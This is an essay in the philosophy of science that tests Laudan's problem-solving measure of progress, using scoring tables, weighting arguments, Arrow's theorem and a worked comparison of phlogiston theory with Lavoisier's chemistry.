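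The earlier example, with seven shared solutions, five gains and three losses, shows how much the scores depend on the choice of list. Suppose both sides think the seven shared problems need solving, but supporters of the old theory recognise only one of the five gained problems, and supporters of the new theory recognise only two of the three lost ones. The new side's list then has fourteen problems and the old side's has eleven, with ten on both. The table scores the theories as before, taking off one point for each anomaly and assuming there are no conceptual problems.

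| Problems counted | New theory | Old theory | New theory's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those on both lists | 8 − 2 = 6 | 9 − 1 = 8 | −2 |
| All those on either list | 12 − 3 = 9 | 10 − 5 = 5 | +4 |
| The new side's list | 12 − 2 = 10 | 9 − 5 = 4 | +6 |
| Each side's own list | 12 − 2 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | +1 |

The old theory wins if we count only the problems on both lists, because that leaves out four of the new theory's five gains. Counting this way seems unfair to scientists whose main achievement was discovering and answering new questions. It would be especially unfair where the older scientists could not have recognised a problem because they lacked the instruments to observe the fact that gave rise to it.

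The new theory does best on its own supporters' list, which leaves out one of the losses. Someone who learned the subject after the revolution might use this list without noticing that there were others to choose from. If both theories were scored on the old side's list, the new theory would get 8 − 3 = 5, four points behind the old theory's 10 − 1 = 9. Pearce (1987), in *Research Traditions, Incommensurability and Scientific Progress*, credits Popper with stressing that theories arise in response to a given set of problems. If that is right, we should expect each theory to do well on the list of the people who developed it.

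If we score each theory on its own side's list, the old theory has solved ten of its eleven problems (91 per cent) and the new one has solved twelve of its fourteen (86 per cent). The new theory is one point ahead if we subtract unsolved problems from solved ones, but the old theory is ahead if we compare percentages. Neither result is much use for comparing the theories, because the two lists contain different problems.

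Counting every problem that appears on either list seems the best of these rules for measuring Kuhn losses. It is the only one that includes all three losses and all five gains and scores both theories on every problem. It also fits Laudan's comparative definition of an anomaly. We would still have to leave out questions with false presuppositions and use the same test of a solution for both theories.

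This rule does not end the disagreement Doppelt describes, because including a problem affects the score only if the problem is given some weight. A supporter of the old theory could agree to list all fifteen problems and then say that the four unfamiliar gains are worth nothing. The new theory would go from four points ahead to four points behind, the same score as on the old side's list.

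## Weighting problems by importance

Laudan never meant every problem to count equally. Explaining the tides is a bigger achievement than explaining the colour of one mineral, and a measure of progress ought to reflect that. But if problems are weighted by importance, supporters of an old theory can admit that its successor solves five new problems and still insist that four of them are trivial. To answer them, we need a way to judge importance that doesn't depend on which theory we prefer.

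### Laudan's criteria

*Progress and Its Problems* contains guidelines for judging importance but no formula. Moser lists four reasons for treating a solved problem as important:

- A rival theory has solved it. Once Wegener had explained why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, geologists who believed in fixed continents had more need to explain it too.
- Some other theory has failed to solve it. The old quantum theory gave the wrong values for Van Vleck's *C*, so the new quantum mechanics deserved extra credit for getting 1/3.
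- It concerns a basic process, one to which scientists expect to reduce others. Mechanical philosophers thought that all natural change came from bodies pushing one another, so collisions mattered more to them than magnets did.
- It is more general, in the sense that any solution to it also solves the other problem. Explaining why all the planets have elliptical orbits is more important than explaining why Mars has one.

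Anomalies also weigh more if the theory's error is large. Pauling's value for *C* was nearly fourteen times the correct one and Pauli's less than five times, so Pauling's should count more heavily against the old quantum theory. An anomaly also weighs more the older it is, that is, the longer attempts to solve it within the theory have failed. The excess motion in Mercury's orbit was a worse anomaly for Newton's theory in 1915 than it would have been if astronomers had first noticed it the year before. This makes sense only if we measure an anomaly's age from the first failed attempts to solve it, not from the date when a rival theory solved it.

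Some of these criteria can't help us choose between two theories. By definition, each gained or lost problem is one that one theory has solved and the other has failed to solve. So a rival's success or failure at solving a problem is no reason to weight gains differently from losses.

Whether a process is basic depends on the research tradition. A Cartesian who thinks that contact is basic will give great weight to the problem of what causes gravity, while a Newtonian who treats attraction as basic will give it very little. Weighting problems this way therefore brings back the disagreement about which facts need explaining.

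Generality depends less on the tradition, but it applies only when one problem contains the other, so we can't use it to compare the tides with the rainbow. And if we list both the orbits of all the planets and the orbit of Mars, we count Mars twice.

Weighting anomalies by age tends to favour a new theory at first. The old theory's failures may go back decades, while a Kuhn loss becomes an anomaly only when the new theory appears. Newton's failure to explain why the planets all orbit in the same direction was new in 1687 and 109 years old when Laplace proposed his explanation. Some initial leniency is reasonable, because scientists have had no time to make repairs. But losses then weigh least when scientists are deciding whether to accept the new theory.

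The deduction for an anomaly also varies from problem to problem with the anomaly's age and the size of the error. The earlier result, that the theory with more solutions scores higher however heavily anomalies count, assumed a fixed ratio between the deduction and the credit for a solution. In the usual example, both theories solve seven problems, the new theory alone solves five, and the old theory alone solves three. Each solution earns one point. If the five gained problems are recent, the old theory might lose only half a point for each, while the new theory might lose two points for each of the three lost problems because they have gone unrepaired for so long. The new theory would then score 12 − 6 = 6 and the old one 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, so the theory with fewer solutions would score higher.

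### No scale and no exchange rate

Even if we know which of two problems is more important, Laudan's criteria don't measure how much more important it is. Explaining the orbits of all six planets known to Newton might be worth six times as much as explaining the orbit of Mars, or only slightly more. We also don't know how to combine the criteria when they conflict. For example, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was old but tiny, about 43 seconds of arc a century.

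Shan calls this the problem of quantitative weighing and illustrates it with two imaginary theories. One has solved 50 significant empirical problems and faces 10 significant anomalies and conceptual problems, while the other has solved 10 and faces 50. Laudan's formula ranks the first theory higher. Shan finds the formula too simple to be useful, because empirical problems vary in significance and it is unclear how to quantify these differences. It is also not obvious that anomalies and conceptual problems can be measured in the same unit.

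The objection is older than Laudan's book. Shan finds versions of it in R. G. Collingwood, and later in Nicholas Rescher (1984) and Scott Kleiner (1993). Collingwood held the especially strict view that if anything is lost, nobody can weigh the loss against the gain. On that view, only keeping all earlier gains could guarantee progress.

The lack of an exchange rate between empirical and conceptual problems can decide the result by itself. In the earlier example, the new theory led by four points before we considered conceptual problems, which then cost it six points and the old theory one. Now let a point of conceptual trouble be worth *e* points of empirical success. The new theory's lead is

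4 − 5*e*,

so it is ahead if *e* is below 0.8 and behind if *e* is above 0.8. A historian who thinks conceptual problems matter three-quarters as much as empirical ones will reach the opposite verdict from one who thinks they matter equally.

If Laudan is right about how standards change, we can't find one rate for weighing empirical against conceptual problems across the whole history of science either. Koertge points out that the rules for this weighing also change on Laudan's account. Anyone counting problems would have to state whose rate they use, just as they have to state whose measurements they use.

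### How much the weights can change

A lost problem of weight *w* reduces the new theory's lead by (1 + *k*)*w* points, and a critic can triple that reduction either by splitting the problem into three problems of weight *w* each or by tripling *w*. A rule against splitting problems is therefore not much use without a limit on weights. Weights are also easier to manipulate, because a critic can multiply a weight by 1.7, while splitting a problem can only multiply the loss by a whole number.

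Although we don't know the right weights, we can work out how unequal they would have to be to change the result. Let every weight lie between 1 and *r*, so that the most important problem counts at most *r* times as much as the least important. The worst case for the new theory is that all its gains have weight 1 and all its losses have weight *r*. Leaving conceptual problems aside, it is certain to stay ahead only if

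*g* > *rl*.

With five gains and three losses, the guarantee fails once *r* reaches 5/3, because the three losses can then weigh as much as the five gains and the theories can tie. In general, it fails once *r* reaches *g*/*l*, which is also how many times more finely a critic would have to divide the losses than the gains. The table gives this ratio for several changes of theory, with one point subtracted for each anomaly.

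| Gains | Losses | New theory's lead with equal weights | Value of *r* at which the lead is no longer safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 1.67 |
| 102 | 100 | 4 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | None |
| 50 | 10 | 80 | 5 |

In the first three rows the new theory leads by four points, but some of these leads are more secure than others. A theory with 102 gains and 100 losses could fall behind if the losses were, on average, slightly more important than the gains, whereas one with two gains and no losses can't fall behind under any weighting. Reporting *g*/*l* beside the lead would show this difference, which Laudan's formula leaves out.

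The last row corresponds to Shan's example if all the difficulties are anomalies and each theory has solved exactly the problems that are anomalies for the other. Reversing that result would require giving the losses at least five times the weight of the gains, so Laudan's formula seems reliable enough there even without exact weights. Shan's objection is much stronger when the numbers are close.

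The calculation doesn't help against someone who gives four of the five gains no weight, because no finite *r* covers the difference. Both sides have to agree that every problem on the list is worth something, and roughly how much the most important could be worth. This still requires much less agreement than setting a weight for each problem.

The worst case is also extreme, since it requires every loss to be important and every gain minor. Suppose instead that we toss a coin to give each of the eight gained and lost problems a weight of 1 or 3. Some problems can then count three times as much as others, well over the limit of 5/3, yet the new theory leads in 219 of the 256 equally likely outcomes, ties in 28 and falls behind in only 9.

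So weights unrelated to which theory solved each problem will rarely reverse even this modest lead. If a proposed set of weights does reverse it, the old theory may have solved the more important problems, or the person who chose the weights may prefer the old theory. If they chose the weights after seeing the scores, it is hard to tell which, and they may not know themselves. People who have spent years on a problem can sincerely think it more important than it is.

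It is therefore better to fix the weights before anyone knows the scores. We could ask people to rate a plain description of each fact, such as "the planets all travel round the sun in the same direction", without telling them which theory explained it. They could use only two of Laudan's criteria, generality and whether the process is basic, since the others depend on how well some theory has done. But for a famous revolution, anyone competent to judge importance will already know which theory solved which problems. The ratio *g*/*l* is particularly useful in such cases because nobody has to choose weights to calculate it.

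### The theory of acids as a test

Adjustable weights also make Laudan's model hard to test. Laudan described his book as first of all a descriptive model of what has influenced scientists' decisions, and wanted critics to check whether it fits the facts. *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* reports one such check, finding that chemists preferred Liebig's theory of acids to Lavoisier's, although Liebig's had two more major conceptual problems.

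On Laudan's rule, empirical gains could have made up the difference. If each major conceptual problem costs one point and *k* = 1, Liebig's lead is

2(*g* − *l*) − 2,

which is positive if his theory had at least two more gains than losses. It did have some gains. Liebig treated an acid as a compound whose hydrogen a metal can replace. This covered acids without oxygen, and it also explained why phosphoric acid forms three different salts with sodium: the metal can replace one, two or all three of its hydrogen atoms. A full count would also need to include whatever Lavoisier's theory explained and Liebig's didn't.

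A defender of Laudan's model could also appeal to weights. Acids without oxygen contradicted Lavoisier's central claim, so their existence could reasonably count as more serious than all of Liebig's conceptual problems together. The model would then fit the chemists' choice. But if we pick that weight because it produces the fit, the fit is no evidence for the model. The case is a problem for the descriptive claim mainly because it shows how easily a defender could make the model fit almost any choice.

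Whether chemists should have preferred Liebig's theory is a separate question. If they made a mistake, their choice doesn't count against a rule about what scientists should accept. The later revival of Lavoisier's approach doesn't show that they were mistaken, because they couldn't have known about it when they chose.

However, Laudan connected the two questions. According to Koertge, he thought the best model of rationality was the one that fitted most of our shared intuitions about particular scientific decisions. If we were confident that the chemists had chosen well, that would be some evidence against a rule that favoured Lavoisier. But we would need to know much more about the evidence in 1840 to be confident of that.

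### Using rankings instead of weights

Perhaps we could avoid numerical weights by ranking theories on each criterion and then combining the rankings. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, investigated this using a theorem about voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could combine its members' rankings of several options into a single ranking. He proposed four conditions:

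- The rule must work whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society must prefer it too.
- Society's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences may always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four conditions if there are at least three options. Okasha replaces the voters with Kuhn's five criteria for a good theory (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness). Each criterion ranks the available theories, and Arrow's conditions seem as reasonable for theories as for elections. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to combine the criteria and no way to single out the right one, but Arrow's theorem implies that there is no acceptable way to combine them if we have only rankings.

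Majority voting across criteria can fail to pick a best theory. Suppose theories A, B and C rank in that order for accuracy, B, C, A for scope, and C, A, B for simplicity. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so each theory loses to another.

A plain count of solved problems avoids this difficulty. We can treat each problem as a ballot with a mark beside every theory that solves it. Ranking theories by their total marks, with the highest total first, can't produce a cycle. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because it concerns rules that must handle any rankings, whereas these ballots only sort theories into those that solve the problem and those that don't.

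The theorem does apply if all we have is one ranking of three or more theories by their empirical record and another by their freedom from conceptual problems. We could get an answer by letting the empirical record always prevail and using conceptual problems only to break ties. Okasha considers a similar rule, in which fit with the data always prevails, and objects that data contain errors, so we shouldn't always prefer the theory that fits them best. Laudan would have objected too, since he thought conceptual problems were at least as important as empirical ones.

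Arrow's conditions can be met when there are only two theories, and Okasha notes that Kuhn's own examples are mostly contests between two. But this helps little in the case of acids. If Liebig's theory had the better empirical record and Lavoisier's had fewer conceptual problems, each would win on one criterion and majority voting would give a tie. Dividing the criteria more finely would break the tie, but the result would then depend on how we divided them. Okasha sees the same difficulty in Kuhn's remark that Copernicus's theory had simpler mathematics than Ptolemy's but took as much work to calculate with. If we treat these as two kinds of simplicity, we have to decide how much each one counts.

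Okasha's preferred solution, which comes from the economist Amartya Sen, is to use more information than rankings contain. If we know how much better one theory is on each criterion, and can compare those amounts across criteria, acceptable rules exist. Statisticians have one for choosing between curves that fit the same data. The Akaike score of a curve is

log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters,

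where the log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits. A straight line with two parameters and a log-likelihood of −20 scores −22. A parabola with three parameters and a log-likelihood of −19.5 scores −22.5, so the line is better despite fitting slightly less well. One extra parameter has to improve the log-likelihood by more than one unit to be worth having.

This sets how much fit a gain in simplicity is worth, and statisticians defend it by how well a curve is likely to predict new data. Nobody has a comparable argument for how many anomalies are as bad as one inconsistency. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes avoiding Arrow's result by using the same set of verdicts for every criterion. That requires less precision, but scientists would still have to agree on what makes a verdict on simplicity equivalent to one on accuracy. Okasha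 also warns that richer information may return us to Kuhn's position, with many acceptable rules and no way to choose between them.

Others have questioned whether rational choice requires a complete ranking. Bradley argues that a more nuanced view of what rationality demands avoids the impossibility, and *Scientific rationality by degrees* (2017) argues that theory choice can be "rational enough". For counting problems, the natural way to demand less is to use a partial ranking, which puts one theory above another only if every acceptable set of weights favours it and otherwise leaves the two unranked.

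The bound on weights gives such a ranking. If we accept any weights between 1 and 2, a new theory ranks above its predecessor when it has more than twice as many gains as losses. Seven gains and three losses are enough, but five gains and three losses leave the theories unranked, and scientists could reasonably prefer either. With *r* = 1 we get a simple count, in which any surplus of gains is progress. As *r* increases, fewer changes qualify, and with no limit on *r*, the only changes that qualify are those with cumulative retention, where no solved problems are lost. Choosing *r* is still a judgement about importance, but people who would never agree on fifteen separate weights might agree on *r*.

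## A trial count: phlogiston against Lavoisier's chemistry

Most of the gains and losses so far have been invented, but the Chemical Revolution offers some real ones. In the late eighteenth century, most European chemists gave up phlogiston for Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry. Kuhn's best-known example of a lost explanation, phlogiston theory's account of why metals are alike, comes from this change. Philosophers still disagree about whether the evidence clearly favoured Lavoisier, so the case is a good test of the method.

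### Two accounts of burning

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl taught that things burn because they contain phlogiston, which they release as they burn. In his theory, a heated metal also loses phlogiston and turns into a powder called a calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, restores the metal. Vihalemm (2000), in *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory*, points out that this was useful in practice because people could use it to work out how to recover lost metal, by adding charcoal, oil, resin or fat to the melting pot.

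Lavoisier reversed this account. On his theory, a burning body takes in oxygen, a calx is a metal combined with oxygen, and charcoal restores the metal by removing the oxygen. Priestley, the English chemist who defended phlogiston longest, compared the two theories in 1796. Stahl's followers held that each metal was a compound of phlogiston and its own calx, while Lavoisier's followers held that metals were simple substances.

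In *Reflections on Phlogiston*, Lavoisier claimed to have deduced all his explanations from one simple principle about "pure air", his early name for oxygen. But he also needed caloric, a weightless fluid of heat. He thought oxygen gas was oxygen combined with caloric, and that burning gives off heat because the caloric escapes when the oxygen joins a solid or a liquid.

### Choosing a phlogiston theory and a date

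By 1790 there were several phlogiston theories. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, describe versions by Henry Cavendish, Richard Kirwan, Priestley, Carl Wilhelm Scheele and others. These contradict one another, so nobody can credit phlogiston with the successes of all of them. Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, considers Cavendish's 1784 version the strongest answer to Lavoisier. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, objects that Chang never says how to decide which version is best.

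Cavendish had found that hydrogen and oxygen explode to form water. Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of the two gases. Cavendish, in *Experiments on Air*, preferred to say that both gases already contain water. Hydrogen was water with extra phlogiston, and oxygen was water that had lost its phlogiston, so mixing them restored ordinary water. He also gave a rule for translating between the two theories:

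adding oxygen = removing phlogiston + adding water.

Cavendish could use this rule to redescribe most reactions in which Lavoisier said a body takes up oxygen. He therefore thought it would be very difficult to decide between the theories by experiment. He stayed with phlogiston because it "explains all phenomena, at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" (quoted in Chang).

Kirwan thought that phlogiston was hydrogen. He thought that when a metal is heated, its hydrogen combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, which stays in the calx, and that at higher temperatures the two gases form water instead. But chemists could get carbon dioxide out of a calx only when the calx contained carbon as an impurity. Kirwan could not show by experiment that hydrogen and oxygen form carbon dioxide, and in 1791 he gave up phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry wins more easily against Kirwan's theory than against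 Cavendish's, which is a closer rival. The main count below uses Cavendish's theory, with Kirwan's as a check.

The count is set at the end of 1790. According to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, Lavoisier had a reasonably full theory only after he learned of the composition of water in 1783. He published his textbook in 1789, and Kirwan was still defending phlogiston. Cavendish's judgement was six years old by 1790, and he may have changed his mind. Kirwan told a French colleague in 1787 that Cavendish had renounced phlogiston, though Cavendish never said so publicly.

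### Fourteen facts

The table lists fourteen facts that chemists were discussing by 1790. The verdicts only illustrate the method. They rest on reports by historians and philosophers, including Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766-1791*, none of whom has scored the theories this way. "Yes" means someone on that side gave an explanation from which the fact follows, whether or not the explanation was true. The phlogiston column credits Cavendish with older or borrowed explanations that fit his theory.

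| Fact to explain | Phlogiston (Cavendish) | Lavoisier | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metals gain weight when they turn into calces | Yes | Yes | Chang |
| Hydrogen and oxygen explode to form water | Yes | Yes | Chang |
| Hot iron turns steam into hydrogen | Yes | Yes | Chang |
| Lead calx heated in hydrogen becomes lead, and water appears | Yes | Yes | Chang |
| Mercury calx heated on its own becomes mercury and gives off oxygen | Yes | Yes | Blumenthal and Ladyman |
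| Calces without carbon give off no carbon dioxide | Yes | Yes | Blumenthal and Ladyman |
| Heat turns solids into liquids and liquids into gases | No | Yes | Blumenthal and Ladyman |
| Drying hydrogen does not change its properties | No | Yes | Blumenthal and Ladyman |
| Metals are alike | Yes | No | Kuhn |
| Manganese ore dissolves completely in acid if sugar is added | Yes | No | Chang |
| Burning metals give off heat | Disputed | Yes | Chang |
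| Burning charcoal gives off heat, although the product is a gas | Disputed | No | Chang |
| Gunpowder burns without any outside air | Disputed | No | Chang |
| Muriatic (hydrochloric) acid is an acid, although nobody can get oxygen out of it | No | No | Chang |

Both sides explained the first six facts. Cavendish's rule covers most of them, and he attributed any carbon dioxide in calces to the fire or to long exposure to the atmosphere. Listing more reactions of this kind would raise both scores equally, so it matters little which ones the table includes.

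It also matters little that some chemists disputed one of the six. Kusch reports that several German phlogiston chemists denied in 1790 and 1791 that fresh mercury calx gives off oxygen. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt repeated the experiment before more than a dozen witnesses, using some calx his opponents had sent, and most of the opponents soon conceded. A strict count for 1790 might leave the fact out, but Lavoisier's lead would be the same.

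Lavoisier's mistaken theory that all acids contain oxygen does not count against him. He even listed as an element the "muriatic radical" that he thought would remain once the oxygen was removed from muriatic acid. Cavendish had already pointed out in 1784 that this acid did not fit the theory. But phlogiston chemists had no good explanation of its acidity either, so the problem was unsolved on Laudan's definition, and unsolved problems count against neither theory.

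The entry for manganese ore shows that a loss can be minor. Scheele thought that the ore needs phlogiston to dissolve, and that sugar supplies it. Chang says that Lavoisier's followers ignored such observations. They could easily have replied that sugar removes oxygen from the ore, since Cavendish's rule works in both directions. The table counts a loss because it includes only explanations that people actually gave, but the loss seems to come from neglect more than from any weakness in Lavoisier's theory.

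The three disputed entries all depend on whether phlogiston explains heat. Stahl thought that escaping phlogiston produces the heat and light of a fire. If Cavendish can use this explanation, it covers burning metals and charcoal. Lavoisier had difficulty explaining the heat from charcoal because no gas condenses when it burns. He also had difficulty with gunpowder, because its oxygen is in a solid and should have little caloric to release. Claude-Louis Berthollet, later one of his closest allies, raised the gunpowder objection.

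Cavendish probably cannot borrow Stahl's explanation of heat. In Cavendish's theory, the phlogiston of a burning metal stays in the calx as part of the water there, and he thought that heat was a form of motion. Gunpowder is also a problem for Stahl, because it can burn without surrounding air, and he held that burning stops when the surrounding air can take up no more phlogiston. A phlogiston chemist would have to say that something in the powder takes it up instead. But Chang cites Douglas Allchin's finding that many chemists accepted oxygen to explain weights and kept phlogiston to explain what we would now call energy, so the phlogiston explanation of heat still had supporters in 1790.

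### Five scores

The next table uses the same scoring as the earlier examples, with *k* = 1 and no deduction yet for conceptual problems. Lavoisier's theory is the new one, so *g* counts its gains and *l* its losses.

| Rule for crediting solutions | *s* | *g* | *l* | Lavoisier | Phlogiston | Lavoisier's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavendish, with Stahl's explanation of heat | 7 | 2 | 4 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 11 − 2 = 9 | −4 |
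| Cavendish, without it | 6 | 3 | 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 8 − 3 = 5 | +2 |
| Cavendish, without Stahl on heat or Scheele on manganese ore | 6 | 3 | 1 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 7 − 3 = 4 | +4 |
| Kirwan | 7 | 2 | 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 0 |
| Only explanations that are true as now understood | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 0 − 8 = −8 | +16 |

The result of the contest with Cavendish depends on whether we credit phlogiston with explaining the heat from burning. If we do, one of Lavoisier's gains becomes a shared solution and two unsolved problems become losses, which moves the lead six points toward phlogiston. A phlogiston chemist could fairly say that heat from burning is a single problem and that Lavoisier failed to solve it in general. If we therefore merge the three entries into one, phlogiston leads by two points when we count Stahl's explanation, and the theories tie when we don't.

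Kirwan held that hydrogen contains no water, so he could explain why drying it makes no difference. He also agreed with Lavoisier that oxygen contains more fire than any other gas, so the count credits him with explaining the heat of burning metals, but not the heat of burning charcoal or gunpowder. The count accepts his treatment of mercury calx as an exception, but he loses as much because pure calces don't give off carbon dioxide, so the result is a tie.

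But that failure was far more serious for Kirwan than losing one point in fourteen, because it left him unable to show that metals contain hydrogen, the central claim of his theory. An unweighted count scores this no worse than Lavoisier's silence about sugar and manganese ore, so weights seem indispensable, at least here. The weights needn't be precise. Any weighting that gives the carbon dioxide entry more weight than the manganese entry, and leaves the others equal, puts Lavoisier ahead of Kirwan.

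The last row shows little about 1790, even though it looks decisive. It counts six facts in Lavoisier's favor that Cavendish explained equally well on the evidence of the time, and it removes every loss.

### Kitcher's case and Chang's reply

Philip Kitcher argues in *The Advancement of Science* (1993) that by the mid-1780s Lavoisier could deal consistently with "a far greater range" of experimental results than any phlogiston theory could. He grants there was no clear difference at first. Phlogiston chemists reasonably accepted that metals absorb something from the air, and tried to combine this with the old idea that metals also give off phlogiston. Kitcher follows Kirwan's attempt until it breaks down, and says the rest of the story is much the same.

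Chang replies that Kitcher needed to show this. Kitcher discusses Cavendish's 1766 view that hydrogen is pure phlogiston, but not his improved version of 1784. Chang also complains that Kitcher mentions Lavoisier's problems with heat and acids only in passing but discusses his opponents' problems at length. Chang finds it difficult to say which theory was less adequate. He thinks a clear verdict would require an agreed numerical measure of how well a theory covers a variety of phenomena, and no such measure exists.

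The trial count supports Chang about the reactions involving weight. Lavoisier has no advantage over Cavendish on any of the first six facts, so if his range really was far greater, the evidence must come from elsewhere. But a list of Lavoisier's failures doesn't show that phlogiston did better. Chang rightly insists that whenever phlogiston theory got something wrong, we should ask whether Lavoisier got it right. We should also ask whether phlogiston theory got right what Lavoisier got wrong. Priestley, for example, passed nitrous vapour into distilled water and saw the water grow warm, sparkle, and turn blue and then green. Chang says Lavoisier's side dismissed this phenomenon, but he reports no phlogiston explanation of the colours, and without one they are not an anomaly in Laudan's sense. The same is true of muriatic acid and perhaps of gunpowder.

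Blumenthal and Ladyman reach a much firmer verdict than Chang. They think that by 1790–91 a detailed comparison overwhelmingly favoured Lavoisier. Part of their case is that phlogiston chemists contradicted one another about almost everything. Chang answers that this disagreement doesn't make any one of them unreasonable. That seems right, and the disagreement also doesn't affect a count that credits a single version of phlogiston theory.

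They have a better argument against Cavendish in particular, because they find a contradiction within his own theory. In 1785 he made nitrous acid by passing sparks through oxygen and nitrogen, and explained that the nitrogen had lost its phlogiston. Blumenthal and Ladyman compare this with his account of calces. Losing phlogiston has to mean two different things:

in a calx: −phlogiston = +oxygen − water

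in nitrous acid: −phlogiston = +oxygen + water.

Cavendish noticed a mismatch but thought it affected only how dilute the acid would be. He always had water present in these experiments, so he did not have to look further. In Laudan's terms, the mismatch is an internal conceptual problem, and a serious one for a theory whose main strength was its translation rule.

Lavoisier had conceptual problems too. His chemistry depended on weighing, yet caloric weighed nothing. Oxygen, which he thought caused acidity, was supposed to give a property to whatever contained it, much as phlogiston was. If Cavendish can use Stahl's explanation of heat, Lavoisier comes out ahead only if phlogiston's conceptual problems subtract at least five points more than his own. Blumenthal and Ladyman would probably say that they do, and Chang, who finds no contradictions in Cavendish's theory, would not. So they disagree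 mostly about entries that aren't among the fourteen facts.

A longer list of facts might also change the result. Ball notes that phlogiston chemists had explanations of respiration and plant growth, and that the geologist James Hutton took coal to be sunlight that plants had stored as phlogiston. Lavoisier thought the heat of a fire came from the oxygen, so he had no reason to ask how the fuel got its heat. Kusch reports that Chang lists whole fields that only one side considered important, such as meteorology for the phlogiston chemists and the chemistry of salts for Lavoisier's side. A field is too big to count as one problem, and nobody has divided these two into problems the size of the others. Counting each field as one problem anyway would add one to each side and leave the lead unchanged.

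### The resemblance of metals

Lavoisier could not explain why metals are alike, because he treated each metal as a separate element with no ingredient in common with the others. Physicists now explain the shine and electrical conductivity of metals by electrons that move freely through them. The essay *Lost in innovation the case of phlogiston* treats this as confirming a key prediction of phlogiston chemistry. It quotes the chemist Gilbert Lewis, who in 1926 described phlogiston as an almost weightless substance that bodies gain or lose in certain reactions. Electrons are gained and lost in roughly this way when a metal combines with oxygen.

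The comparison between phlogiston and electrons is attractive but loose. Blumenthal and Ladyman object that phlogiston chemists took charcoal and hydrogen to be nearly pure phlogiston, while neither consists mostly of electrons. Kusch adds that Lewis made a varied set of theories look more uniform than it was, and that Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on phlogiston and electricity, found Lavoisier's system more useful for his research. Phlogiston chemists were right that metals share something that explains their likeness, but they were wrong about what it was and about nearly everything else.

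The later explanation doesn't cancel the loss when we compare phlogiston theory with Lavoisier's, because his theory didn't include free electrons and no chemist in 1790 could have appealed to them. As with Van Vleck's *C*, the problem counts as shared only if we compare the old theory with a later successor, here present-day science.

Vihalemm denies that there was a loss even in 1790. He divides phlogiston theory into a scientific part, which described burning and the recovery of metals as opposite processes, and an older habit of explaining properties by "principles" that carry them. Lavoisier dropped only the second, so in Vihalemm's view no real scientific achievement was lost. Klein (2014) also denies that the two systems belonged to different theoretical traditions. But if explanations by principles don't count for phlogiston theory, they can't count for Lavoisier's chemistry either.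 Chang cites the historian Carleton Perrin's argument that the first five substances in Lavoisier's own table of elements, including caloric and oxygen, were also principles. Without caloric, Lavoisier could not explain the heat that burning metals give off.

If we accept Vihalemm's view about metals anyway and remove only that loss, Lavoisier gains two points against each of Cavendish and Kirwan. He moves ahead of Kirwan, but if Stahl's explanation of heat counts, he is still two points behind Cavendish. So Kuhn's famous example affects the result less than a question about heat that he did not emphasise.

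## Judging progress without a count

Suppose a theory that solves 30 problems gives way to one that solves 20, including 15 that the old theory didn't solve. Both theories solve the other five, so the change brings 15 gains and 25 losses. If each solution adds a point, each anomaly subtracts one, and neither theory has conceptual problems, the old theory scores 30 − 15 = 15 and the new one 20 − 25 = −5. But the new theory comes out ahead if the gains are on average more than 25/15, or about 1.7, times as important as the losses. Several philosophers define progress by something other than the number of problems solved, and some of them can call this change progress without deciding how important each problem is.

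### A true theory that solves less

The case resembles one that Alexander Bird used in *What is Scientific Progress?* (2007) against Kuhn and Laudan. As Shan describes it, scientists accept a false theory and keep deriving new but false solutions from it, which counts as progress on Laudan's measure. If they later replace the theory with a true one that solves fewer problems at first, the change counts as a step backwards. Bird thinks both verdicts are wrong.

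Laudan has a partial answer. Bird stipulates that the new theory is true, but the scientists in the example have to go by their evidence. If all they know is that one theory solves 30 problems and the other 20, it seems reasonable to go on accepting the first while working on the second. Bird can't easily object, because in Bird's view a true belief counts as progress only if scientists have good grounds for it. The example is much more persuasive if the scientists do have good grounds for believing the new theory, such as a few very accurate predictions that a simple count would undervalue.

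*Reevaluando el progreso científico como resolución de problemas* (Islas 2014, *Azafea*) defends Kuhn and Laudan against a related example. In it, a scientist solves a problem that isn't real, as Oresme did with goat's blood and diamonds, and a student later shows that the solution is false. According to Bird, Laudan has to say that science advanced when it gained the solution and went backwards when the student refuted it.

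Islas replies that for Kuhn and Laudan a solution is adequate or inadequate, not true or false, so the student's discovery doesn't count against it. This reply doesn't help much, because if the solution was adequate, science has one fewer adequate solution after giving it up. If it was inadequate, someone has to explain why, and the obvious reason is that goat's blood doesn't split diamonds. If we leave out problems about false facts, as before, and use the later evidence to score both dates, the student's discovery doesn't change the score.

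Islas also argues that science can lose some solutions without losing its ability to solve problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) draws a similar distinction between the problems a theory has solved so far and those it could solve. A true theory with 20 solutions might eventually have 60. This argument is a more promising reply to Bird's case of the true theory, although Islas uses it only against the story about the student. But nobody can count solutions that scientists have yet to find. Islas grants that it would be desirable to agree on how many losses should cast doubt on a tradition's ability to solve problems, which would also require a count.

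### Accumulated knowledge

Bird himself holds that science progresses precisely when it accumulates knowledge, which requires both truth and justification. If the old theory's 30 explanations were all false, none of them was knowledge, so scientists lose no knowledge by giving up 25 of them. If the new theory's 15 gains are true and well supported, they add to knowledge, and the change is progress.

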